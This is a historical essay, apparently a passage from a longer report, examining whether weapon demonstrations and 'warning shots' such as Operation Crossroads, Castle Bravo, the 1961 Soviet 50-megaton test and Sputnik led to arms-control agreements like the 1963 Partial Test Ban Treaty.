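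The Soviet government was no more willing. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and Holloway thinks Stalin saw the talks mostly as a way to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko was well placed to know, though such a late recollection may be unreliable. His remark also suggests that each government was reluctant partly because the other was.

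Secrecy made the American position worse. From November 1945 Groves usually said the Soviets would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and Conant had told Stimson in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four, but secrecy rules kept people who disagreed with Groves from saying so openly. Truman believed Groves, which reduced A, the gain from an agreement in the earlier Franck Report calculation, because a president who expects a twenty-year monopoly has little reason to trade it away. Military planners were no better informed. In January 1946 one group drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

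The growing quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union hurt the talks before they began. In February 1946 someone, probably Groves, leaked news of a Soviet atomic spy ring in Canada. The same month George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent his "Long Telegram", in which he argued that the Soviet Union saw itself in permanent conflict with the West. In March the Soviets missed a deadline to withdraw from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the time Baruch spoke, Truman was close to deciding that concessions would not work.

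Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the negotiations fail, and that clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have saved them. They think inspection was the hardest problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival, because they would have shown foreigners where Soviet plants were and opened up a closed society.

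That is probably correct, though nobody tested it. Baruch's plan did not include an American offer to stop making bombs while inspectors surveyed Soviet uranium. Such an offer would have been a real concession at the first stage, and Stalin's response would have shown whether he meant his approval of inspection in November.

These events support premise 1 fairly well, since leaders on both sides thought the bomb important enough to justify months of negotiation over a new world body. But the bomb's power was also why many of them wanted it. Premise 2 failed even though Byrnes, Baruch and Stalin did not need a more convincing display.

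### Two explosions at Bikini

While Acheson's committee was writing, the navy was preparing to test atomic bombs on ships. In late August 1945, leaders of the Army Air Forces had proposed sinking captured Japanese warships with atomic bombs. The navy's leaders, worried that the bomb would make people think fleets were obsolete, responded by proposing a larger series of tests to measure its effects on ships. Truman approved the plan on January 10, 1946, according to the National Security Archive (2016). The series, called Operation Crossroads, involved about 42,000 people and more than 90 target ships, and it remains the most expensive series of nuclear tests ever held.

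The navy chose Bikini, a remote atoll in the Marshall Islands. It told the 167 inhabitants that the tests were "for the good of mankind" and in March moved them to an island without enough food or water. The islanders thought they would soon be able to go home.

The first explosion was scheduled for May 15. Critics complained that it would send the wrong signal during the UN talks, and Senator Scott Lucas called the operation a "grandiose display of atomic power". Truman postponed it to July 1, which was 17 days after Baruch presented his plan. According to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads*, Congress fully authorized the tests only on June 14, the day Baruch spoke.

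Crossroads was a test by the definition used here, because the navy wanted to learn what the bomb did to its ships, but the audience also made it a demonstration. To support its message that the tests were defensive, the government invited scores of journalists and two observers from each of the other 11 countries on the UN commission, including the Soviet Union. Having foreign representatives watch the bomb explode at a Pacific island was close to what Franck's committee had proposed. But the committee had wanted the United States to be able to say that it had the bomb and had not used it, which was no longer possible after the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945.

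In the first shot, called Able, a B-29 dropped a plutonium bomb with a force of 23 kilotons, slightly more than the usual figure for Trinity. It missed its aiming point by 1,500 to 2,000 feet, sank five ships and damaged about 40 others. The reporters were on ships 20 miles away, too far to feel the blast, and many treated the explosion as little better than a dud. One of Groves's aides, who watched from a similar distance, wrote that he could barely feel the heat or hear the sound.

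Military observers who looked more closely came to a different conclusion. An army colonel wrote that the fleet had "suffered a staggering blow", and he was amused by how often naval officers pointed out that most of the ships were still afloat. An evaluation board for the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly reported that radiation would have killed the crew of every ship within a mile.

Some scientists had expected this. In a public statement before the tests, the Federation of American Scientists warned that the number of ships sunk would be a poor measure of the bomb, because the zone of total destruction covered only about a square mile and might contain just one or two ships. The same area of a city would contain far more to destroy. Oppenheimer told Truman that the effect on ships was a "trivial" question, since the bomb's real use was against cities, and he resigned from the president's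 commission on the tests. A display can make a weapon look weaker than it is, as Able did to the people reporting on it to the public.

The second shot, Baker, on July 25, was much more dramatic. The bomb exploded underwater in the lagoon and threw up a column more than a mile high, containing about a million tons of water, which fell on the ships as radioactive rain and mist. Nine ships eventually sank, but the worst damage was radioactive contamination. The evaluation board called the contaminated ships "radioactive stoves" that would have burned everyone aboard. Within a few days the navy began sending men to scrub them, and the task force's radiation adviser, Stafford Warren, didn't persuade the admiral in charge to stop until about August 10.

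Fewer reporters had stayed for Baker, and the public learned little about the contamination at first. The government kept details of the results secret, and the Manhattan Project's history calls Crossroads "the most publicly advertised secret test ever conducted". The military canceled a planned third explosion, deep underwater, after Groves objected that nothing should interfere with building up the stockpile.

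The evaluation board, chaired by Karl Compton, who had served on the Interim Committee, probably studied the tests more closely than anyone. In a final report finished more than a year later, the board wrote that atomic bombs and other weapons of mass destruction could depopulate large parts of the earth. A naval officer who read a draft said it had scared the hell out of him. Fear of the bomb led the board toward an arms race and even preventive war. It favored international cooperation in principle, but wanted the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons until there was a lasting peace. It also wanted Congress to define when a president could strike a country that was building atomic weapons. The government kept the report secret until 1975.

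### What the timing told Moscow

The two Soviet observers at Bikini were Mikhail Meshcheryakov, the physicist whom Beria would later ask whether the first Soviet explosion looked like an American one, and Simon Peter Alexandrov, who was in charge of finding uranium for the Soviet program. Alexandrov told an American biologist on the trip that the tests were meant "to frighten the Soviets", but that the Soviets were not afraid and had wonderful planes that could bomb American cities. When Americans aboard pointed out that the Baruch Plan would mean destroying all American bombs, the two men answered, "But we don't believe you." Their reports to Moscow expressed "general disappointment" with the first explosion.

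These conversations come from American memoranda, at least some of them probably written by intelligence officers, and the biologist himself suspected that Alexandrov was bluffing. But a few other sources suggest the same thing. In a collection of newspaper reports also called *Operation Crossroads*, a commentator named Lemin, who was probably Soviet, called the tests "atomic diplomacy" in early July and said they encouraged an arms race. Some Americans also hoped the bomb would help them bargain. Conant, who had told senators that control was the only line of defense, argued that the Soviets were more likely to agree to it if the United States kept producing bombs.

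Crossroads can't have caused the Soviet refusal. Gromyko had rejected the main points of the American plan on June 19, 12 days before Able, and by then Stalin's crash program had been running for ten months. American planners also hadn't timed the tests to put pressure on the talks, since they had wanted to finish earlier. But the Soviets' main complaint about the Baruch Plan was that the United States would keep its bombs and go on making more until controls were in place, and exploding two bombs that July could only make this complaint more convincing. Truman could have shown good faith by canceling the tests without giving up much, especially as some scientists thought calculations and models would produce better data.

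The tests also show how hard premise 5 is to satisfy. Truman controlled whether and when they took place, but the navy set their purpose, a bombing error affected what the press saw, and the Soviets interpreted the display for themselves.

### What Americans thought before and after

The American Social Science Research Council saw the tests as a chance to study public reaction to the bomb. It planned national surveys for June and August 1946, using short polls and longer, "intensive" interviews. Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues (1947) reported the findings in full in *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs*. Eberhart (1947), who helped write up the intensive interviews, summarized them for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

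In August, 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb, including people who knew nothing else about world affairs. A third could not say even vaguely what the United Nations was for. Nearly everyone emphasized how destructive the bomb was, and only about 1% said people had exaggerated the danger.

But only a quarter of people admitted to being worried about the atomic bomb when interviewers asked how worried they thought Americans were, and then how worried they were themselves. Half said they weren't worried at all, and many others said they worried very little. Only one in seven of those who weren't worried gave a reason to think there was no real threat, such as the American monopoly or a future defense. Most accepted the danger but said they could do nothing about it or had other things to think about. One person acknowledged that the bomb could wipe out cities, "but I let the government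 worry about it."

This counts against the idea that people demand action once they understand a danger. Eberhart found that the worried and the unworried gave similar answers about the facts. Only 2% thought other countries could never make the bomb, and only 5% thought it would take them ten years or "a long time". Yet those who had heard of the UN were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb. They usually understood this as giving away the secret, though many of them had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. Well over a third expected the United States to invent a defense first, and a large group thought the bomb made peace easier to keep because nobody would dare start a war.

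Earlier polls had found a similar tension between support for an agreement in general and reluctance to give anything up for one. In September 1945, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In October, only 17% favored control through the Security Council, but 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war.

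Eberhart writes that many people were surprised the Bikini bombs had not sunk more ships, but that this did not change the widespread belief that the bomb was in a class of its own. The tests probably disappointed people without making them think much less of the weapon. Nothing in Eberhart's account suggests that the tests made the public more afraid or more willing to accept international control.

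The surveys can't isolate the effect of the Bikini tests. Baruch and Gromyko presented their plans in mid-June, and relations with the Soviet Union worsened all summer, so any change between June and August could have had several causes. There was also no comparable group of people who had missed the news of the tests. Almost everyone already knew about Hiroshima, so the surveys provide little evidence of how people react to seeing such a weapon for the first time.

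Only a third of people remembered seeing the bomb in a film or newsreel. Among those who did, film ranked high as the source that had given them the best idea of the bomb's destructiveness, but very low as a source of information. This gives some support to the idea that seeing is more vivid than reading, although Eberhart does not say whether these people were more worried than others or more in favor of control. She predicted that a "threatening incident" involving the bomb, which this report calls a warning shot, would cause a strong public reaction. The tests were not such an incident because they threatened nobody in the United States.

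### A short period for radical proposals

Zaidi and Dafoe draw one encouraging lesson, that a spectacular new technology, together with a sense of crisis in world politics, can make leaders consider proposals that would normally sound naive. Their main example is the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which would have given an international body ownership of an entire industry in every country, including the United States, the only one with the bomb. This went far beyond the UN Charter of the year before, and nobody seriously proposed anything similar for other weapons in the 1940s. Wellerstein also describes 1946 as a year when almost anything seemed possible, and notes that even some army generals supported banning the bomb or creating a world government.

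In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill treated Bohr as a security risk for suggesting much less than the State Department published in March 1946. Bush and Conant had already proposed international inspection in September 1944, but such ideas became government policy only after Hiroshima. This is the best evidence from the history of the atomic bomb that demonstrating a weapon can bring about a political reckoning.

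It is hard to know how much the display helped the report get a hearing. Zaidi and Dafoe list other reasons: a terrible war had just discredited ordinary politics, the United States was already building new international institutions, the atomic scientists had become famous and well organized, and a president with different advisers had replaced Roosevelt. Hiroshima made the scientists famous, but the other factors might have helped a plan for control even if the United States had announced the bomb without using it.

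The American government also had only about six months in which it might have made a generous offer. It spent the first three writing a plan and the next three letting Baruch change it. The Moscow agreement came in December 1945, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the administration had given up whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946. In September Baruch told Truman that international control was nowhere in sight. Congress had begun the year with a bill for an open, civilian atomic program, but by August it had passed a law that kept civilians in charge and allowed the death penalty for betraying atomic secrets. People who hope a demonstration will lead to an agreement would do well to draft the agreement beforehand.

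Radical proposals other than international control also became respectable. While only the United States had the bomb, several generals, including Curtis LeMay, and some intellectuals argued for using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was close to being a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. They had the same fear as Lilienthal's board but reached the opposite conclusion about what it justified.

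By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer had given up on the talks, and he went to see Frederick Osborn, who had replaced Baruch, to ask that the United States withdraw. The UN kept the talks going until November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

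## The hydrogen bomb tests and the road to the 1963 test ban

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, several American scientists and officials called for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It would get much of its energy from fusing hydrogen nuclei and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb program, told his colleagues on October 5 that a crash program was "the way to stay ahead". Lawrence and Teller lobbied for it too. Some opponents reversed the argument for demonstrating weapons. They thought countries were more likely to forgo a weapon if nobody had shown it was possible.

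### The advice of October 1949

The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met in Washington over the last weekend of October, and all eight opposed it. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. But the bomb would probably need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors could make only by making less plutonium for ordinary bombs. The bomb would also destroy hundreds of square miles at once, so nobody could use it only on military targets. The members still supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report they recommended developing atomic weapons for the battlefield and studying how to produce more bomb material.

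Six members of the General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise not to build the hydrogen bomb, whatever the Soviets did. They wrote in the majority annex that it would be much better for humanity if nobody showed that such a weapon could work, at least until world opinion changed (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They recommended that the government instead declassify enough to tell the public how destructive the bomb would be and that nobody could explore it without building and testing one.

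Conant supported bombing Japan in 1945 and later said that nothing less would have woken the world up. In 1949 he led the opposition to the hydrogen bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes his complaint that he felt he was seeing the same film, "and a punk one, for the second time". His two positions can be reconciled because the weapons were at different stages. By the summer of 1945 the atomic bomb was almost finished, and the project's physicists expected it to work. In 1949 nobody knew whether a hydrogen bomb could work, so keeping rivals in doubt still had some value.

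The majority had trouble explaining why Stalin would follow the American example. Oppenheimer told the physicist Luis Alvarez that the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, couldn't see why. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for this hope. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948.

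### The Fermi-Rabi annex

The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, which would leave the United States free to go ahead if the Soviets refused. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, for two reasons:

1. Nobody could be confident in a hydrogen bomb without exploding one. The whole committee agreed that no experiment short of a full test would settle whether a design worked.
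2. Other countries could detect a test from outside. An American plane over the North Pacific had just picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic bomb.

If the Soviets broke the pledge, the United States would very probably find out, and it could still retaliate with its atomic bombs. This avoided the problem of how to inspect a closed society, which was probably the main reason the 1946 talks failed.

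The pledge could not stop secret design work, so a government could prepare, test when it was ready and then have a head start until the other side caught up. But the other side could do the same theoretical work in the meantime, and a few hydrogen bombs would not have protected the Soviet Union from the much larger American stockpile. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed a weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' actual tests. By Bundy's account, York concluded that the Americans would have had plenty of time to respond even if they had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test.

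Truman never considered a ban that relied on detecting tests. He referred the question of the hydrogen bomb to Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, but nobody on their staff studied such a ban. Fermi and Rabi followed secrecy rules and did not press for one, while Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon sent the president long arguments for the bomb. Oppenheimer warned a State Department official that any plan less strict than the 1946 proposal would cause too much dissent to be approved in time. On January 31, 1950, Truman met with his three advisers for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, was told they could, and said, "we have no choice."

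Bundy thinks Truman made the right decision on the evidence before him, because no president could have survived politically if the Soviets had got the hydrogen bomb first after the United States had given it up. He thinks a ban was still worth proposing, though he doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted it. That seems fair, since the majority's advice depended on Stalin's goodwill and the Fermi-Rabi pledge would have been an easy way to test it.

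The hydrogen bomb design that Truman had approved did not work. Within months, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant calculated that it would need enormous amounts of tritium. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Fermi then found that the fusion reaction would probably die out even if something could start it. Early in 1951, Ulam and Teller worked out a different approach, using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burned. Oppenheimer called this design "technically sweet", and much of the scientific opposition faded.

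### The attempt to postpone the first test

The next attempt to hold back the hydrogen bomb came in 1952. The United States had a design that would probably work and had scheduled a full test, called Mike, for November 1. Acheson had set up a panel to advise him on disarmament, made up of Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and two former State Department officials, John Dickey and Joseph Johnson. Bundy became its secretary, so his later account is partly that of a participant.

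On May 6, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised not to test one. Americans would learn whether the Soviets kept their promise without inspecting Soviet territory. Bush offered this only as an illustration, but he soon argued for it in earnest. Dulles suggested inviting the Soviets to the next American atomic test if they would let Americans attend theirs, which would have made each test a demonstration for the other side.

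By September the panel had put its case in writing. It argued that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that the bomb was possible and give them an urgent reason to build one, and that the debris might contain clues to the design. If both sides had hydrogen bombs, the West could also end up worse off, because the United States and its allies had more big cities to lose. Above all, the panel thought nobody could keep the weapon out of existence once a test had succeeded. Bush added that Truman, who was not running again, should not leave his successor a more dangerous world by holding the test three days before the election.

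John Ferguson, a State Department official, had already objected at the May meeting that an agreement without inspectors would undermine the American position that any disarmament had to begin with disclosure and verification. The government had told the world since 1946 that promises were worthless without inspection, so it found it awkward to make an exception for hydrogen bomb tests. But an agreement not to conduct these tests did not need inspectors, because the tests were visible from abroad.

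Paul Nitze, Acheson's head of policy planning, argued that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it, and that detection from a distance might not always work. This was a stronger objection, though a Soviet violation would have done less damage than he implied, because the United States could have kept its design ready to test. Nitze also hoped that getting the hydrogen bomb first might frighten the Soviets into disarming. This is close to the demonstration argument, except that the United States would keep its weapon as a threat.

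The panel found almost no support. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, dismissed the proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Nobody showed the proposal to Truman. He would have been glad to postpone the test until after the election, but the commission's advisers decided that even a short delay would waste too much money and effort.

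### What Mike taught the Soviet Union

Mike exploded on schedule at Enewetak, an atoll west of Bikini, with a force of about 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT), roughly 500 times that of Trinity. It destroyed the small island it stood on. The cloud rose more than 30 miles and spread about 65 miles wide, according to Ford (2015), a physicist who had worked on the device. Mike weighed about 82 tons and was far too big to drop from a plane.

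The government tried to keep the Mike test secret. Lovett thought any announcement unwise because it might make security breaches harder to punish, according to the National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952). The commission eventually said only that it had carried out experiments "contributing to thermonuclear weapons research", but sailors revealed much more in their letters home. Still, Mike was a test and not a demonstration, because nobody had chosen an audience for it or attached an offer to it. By December the commission was already considering when to hold the next test series, Castle.

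The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that used fusion on August 12, 1953, nine months after Mike. The bomb was far weaker than Mike and used a different design that Soviet physicists had been developing for years, so Mike could hardly have caused the Soviet test. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb with a design comparable to Teller-Ulam in November 1955.

Whether Mike helped the Soviets build the bomb they tested in 1955 is disputed. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argue in *The H-Bomb* that Mike's fallout may have revealed the essential secret, since a competent laboratory would infer from the mix of isotopes that something had strongly compressed the fuel. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told them that the debris could "definitely" have helped, and that the Soviets would have needed about three years to use it. Hirsch and Mathews also found that British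 scientists learned the key to the design from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test.

But there is little sign that the Soviets managed the same with Mike. Andrei Sakharov, one of their leading designers, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the test, but a chemist absentmindedly poured the concentrate down the drain. Most historians now think that Soviet equipment was not good enough in any case. York more plausibly suggests in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Soviets gained mainly from knowing that a much better design existed, because Mike's explosion was so much larger than their own in 1953. The panel had therefore been right that a test would help a rival even if it revealed nothing about how the bomb worked.

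The panel's final report, in January 1953, recommended telling Americans more about the nuclear danger. The new president, Dwight Eisenhower, liked this idea, and it contributed to his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December. But he treated openness as a goal in itself rather than a step toward disarmament, and his defense policy relied more on nuclear weapons than Truman's had.

### Castle Bravo

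On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded Bravo, the first bomb of the Castle series, at Bikini. The designers had predicted about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. They had used a solid fuel containing two forms of lithium and had expected only the lighter one to contribute much. Fast neutrons broke up the heavier form too, producing extra tritium that made the explosion much bigger.

Bravo exploded on a reef, so it sucked up pulverized coral and made it radioactive. The wind carried this ash east. It fell like snow on Rongelap, about 100 miles away, and children played in it. The fallout reached more than 80 Rongelap islanders, about 150 people on Utirik farther east, and 28 American servicemen at a weather station. The navy did not evacuate the Rongelap islanders until about two days later. Many of them had burns and lost hair, and years later many developed thyroid disease. The government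 let them return in 1957, but they left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the island was safe.

On March 11 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that some people had unexpectedly received radiation during a "routine" test, that there were no burns, and that everyone was well. It might have said nothing more, but a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, had been fishing outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. Ash fell on its 23 crew members for hours. They reached their home port of Yaizu on March 14, already sick, and two days later a newspaper published the story. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million the following January without admitting responsibility.

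Bravo was a warning shot, because nobody had planned the harm and it revealed a danger that reached far beyond a few islands. The commission admitted in February 1955 that fallout had made about 7,000 square miles so radioactive that people there might have needed to flee or take shelter to survive. The military had kept most details of the 1946 Baker contamination secret, but it could not do the same with Bravo because a contaminated fishing boat had returned to Japan.

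### From the *Lucky Dragon* to the moratorium

The Japanese public had lived under censorship about Hiroshima and Nagasaki until the American occupation ended in 1952. Now people worried whether their fish was safe to eat. Housewives in Tokyo began a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by the summer of 1955 it had collected more than 30 million signatures. On April 2, 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed that countries stop testing while they negotiated disarmament. Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests, or at least make them safer, but the United States kept testing there for another four years.

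Governments were slower to respond, and officials treated fallout mainly as a public relations problem. The US government studied a moratorium on tests within weeks of Bravo, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles recommended against one, and the National Security Council agreed. That October a British diplomat suggested offering the Soviets a moratorium for propaganda, arguing that there was no risk they would accept. Dulles rejected this too, and in November he persuaded the French premier not to propose a moratorium at the United Nations.

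Bravo also brought scientists back into politics. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, studied Japanese measurements of the ash and worked out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium around the fusion fuel. This explained why the bomb produced so much radioactive fallout. He discussed the test with Bertrand Russell, who had once wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war to prevent an arms race. Russell now wrote a statement for leading scientists from both sides of the Cold War to sign. Einstein agreed to sign it a week before he died in April 1955, and Russell released it in London on July 9.

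The Russell-Einstein Manifesto cited the Japanese fishermen as evidence of what fallout could do, and warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Like Teller's 1945 letter to Szilard, it argued that countries had to abolish war because they would not keep agreements to renounce a weapon once a war had begun. The signers still favored such an agreement as a first step, because it would reduce tension. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides began meeting privately in 1957. Its main request, an end to war, made no progress, but the narrower demand to end tests kept gaining support.

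The demand to stop testing was easier to act on, because a government could meet it without giving up any bombs. The tests themselves did harm, so people could object to them without having to imagine a war. By the late 1950s parents were worrying about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that was turning up in milk and children's teeth. Adlai Stevenson made a test ban an issue in his unsuccessful 1956 presidential campaign. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. Fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths, according to the National Security Archive. Most of the victims could not have known that fallout was the cause, so the fear depended heavily on the few people whose injuries the public had seen.

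Eisenhower was interested in stopping the tests, but Strauss, now the commission's chairman, and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States needed them to keep its lead. Two events in 1958 helped strengthen the case for stopping. In March the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop if others did. In July and August scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 monitoring stations on land, together with ships and aircraft, could detect most explosions down to about 5 kilotons. Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31 if talks on a treaty began. After two final Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped for almost three years.

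### The 50-megaton test

On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began testing again. Sakharov had warned Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that this would favor the United States and damage the talks. Khrushchev replied in front of colleagues that the Soviet Union had to deal with its enemies from a position of strength.

Khrushchev announced the largest test in advance, on October 17. The bomb would be a 50-megaton version of a 100-megaton design. The UN General Assembly voted 87 to 11 to appeal to him not to go ahead. On October 30 a specially modified bomber dropped the bomb over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and it exploded with more than three times the force of Bravo. At about 27 tons, it was too heavy to be a practical weapon. The test was a demonstration meant to intimidate its main audience, the governments of the West.

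There is little sign that the Soviet bomb worked as political pressure. Western governments did not leave Berlin, and Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a settlement there in the same speech that announced the bomb. He also failed to frighten the United States out of testing. It had resumed underground tests in September, and the State Department's document list *October 1961* records that Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, asked President Kennedy on October 9 to approve a comprehensive test program. On October 21 Gilpatric said publicly that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. American tests in the atmosphere began again in April 1962. The United States never tried to match the size of the Soviet bomb, which suggests that American leaders were not very impressed by it as a weapon.

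The Soviet series did add to public anger about fallout. On November 1, two days after the 50-megaton explosion, thousands of American women left their homes and jobs to protest against testing by both sides. But the bomb also gave opponents of a treaty the new argument that a ban would lock in a Soviet lead in very large weapons.

| | Mike, 1952 | Bravo, 1954 | Soviet test, October 1961 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
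| Force | About 10 megatons | 15 megatons | About 50 megatons |
| How the public learned of it | Leaks and a vague announcement | Sick fishermen returned to port | Khrushchev announced it beforehand |
| Injuries the public knew about | None | Fishermen, islanders and servicemen | None |
| Main public reaction | Curiosity and some alarm | A lasting movement against tests | Anger, mostly about fallout |

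Bravo had a larger effect than the more powerful 1961 test, so people were not reacting mainly to the power of the weapons. Bravo mattered more because it hurt people who had nothing to do with the weapon or the Cold War.

### Why the treaty came in 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on August 5, 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It required no inspections. Each country would watch for violations from outside the others' borders, as Fermi and Rabi had proposed 14 years earlier.

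Historians can give at least three explanations for the 1963 test ban: fallout, better detection, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. One way to compare them is by the timing of similar Western offers that the Soviets refused. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, with limited monitoring, in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one without any inspections in September 1961. In August 1962 they proposed a draft close to the final treaty. Khrushchev rejected all three offers, then accepted a ban in July 1963.

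The Cuban crisis can explain why Khrushchev changed his mind in those last 11 months more easily than public fear of fallout, which was strong throughout this period, or the ability to detect large atmospheric explosions, which both sides had developed years earlier. On October 28, the day the crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they should give priority to a test ban, and by December Khrushchev was offering to allow two or three inspections a year. By the definition used here, the crisis was also a warning shot, because it was a near miss that frightened the two men who could sign an agreement.

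But other things changed in the same months. Khrushchev's quarrel with China had become an open break, and a treaty with the West would isolate the Chinese, who were working on their own bomb. Both superpowers had finished long series of tests in 1962 and had less to lose by stopping. Kennedy also worried that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. The Cuban missile crisis probably explains more of the timing than any of these, though nobody can be sure by how much.

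Fallout better explains why there was a test ban to sign. Before Bravo, the proposals to stop testing had come from a handful of advisers working in secret, and nobody had taken them to the president. Afterward, every American and British leader had to answer to a public that wanted the tests to end. Without that pressure, two frightened governments might have chosen another gesture after the Cuban missile crisis, such as the "hotline" they agreed to in June 1963, a teleprinter link for written messages.

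The treaty left out underground tests mostly because they were hard to detect. Small underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, but Khrushchev offered at most three and then withdrew the offer. The two sides gave up on banning underground tests and banned all others. Keeping underground tests legal also suited the American military, whose leaders supported the treaty only after Kennedy promised an active program of underground testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

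A warning shot contributed to real restraint, but getting a treaty took nine years and a second, far more dangerous warning shot. The restraint matched the harm people had seen. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which Bravo had shown them, but didn't limit the number or power of anyone's bombs. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads that year to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The movement against nuclear weapons shrank quickly once the tests were out of sight, a change the historian Paul Boyer described as "from activism to apathy".

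## Sputnik and later displays of power in space

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. It was a metal ball 23 inches across that weighed 184 pounds and carried a radio transmitter but no scientific instruments. Its battery died after three weeks. Unlike fallout, which frightened people because it hurt them, Sputnik harmed nobody. Yet within a year the United States had opened a civilian space agency and begun to pay for science teaching in its schools.

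Thirty-eight days before launching Sputnik, the Soviet government announced that it could send missiles to any part of the world. This capability mattered more militarily than the satellite, because such a missile could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States in about half an hour. But the announcement made little impression on the international press, according to *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022), a study of the American side of the space race. Sputnik was launched on a version of the same missile.

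### Why the satellite mattered more than the missile

The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart attributes the difference to prestige, which a country has when everyone thinks that everyone else admires it. An achievement is most likely to bring prestige if few countries can match it, it gets a lot of attention, and non-experts can tell what it means.

Outsiders had to take the Soviet government's word about its missile, but anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik. Nobody needed to understand rockets to see that the Soviets had reached space first. The achievement was also in technology, where Americans had considered themselves the leaders since 1945.

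Two months after the launch, though, only about 4% of Americans had seen either of the first two Sputniks, according to the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), the record of a meeting at which the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the surveys. Nearly everyone else learned about Sputnik from the news, just as they could have learned about the missile. The satellite's advantage over the missile announcement was probably that nobody could seriously doubt it was there and everybody heard about it at once, rather than that people saw it.

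The American government had known for years that a satellite would have this effect. In 1946 RAND, a research group that advised the Air Force, predicted repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb. Scientific advisers in 1953 and the CIA in 1955 also warned that the first country to launch one would gain great prestige. President Eisenhower took some interest but thought long-range missiles were more urgent. He also wanted the first American satellite to look like a scientific project, so he chose Vanguard, which used a research rocket, over an army rocket that could have reached orbit as early as 1956. He understood the written warnings but thought other things mattered more, much as Roosevelt had when Bohr appealed to him in 1944.

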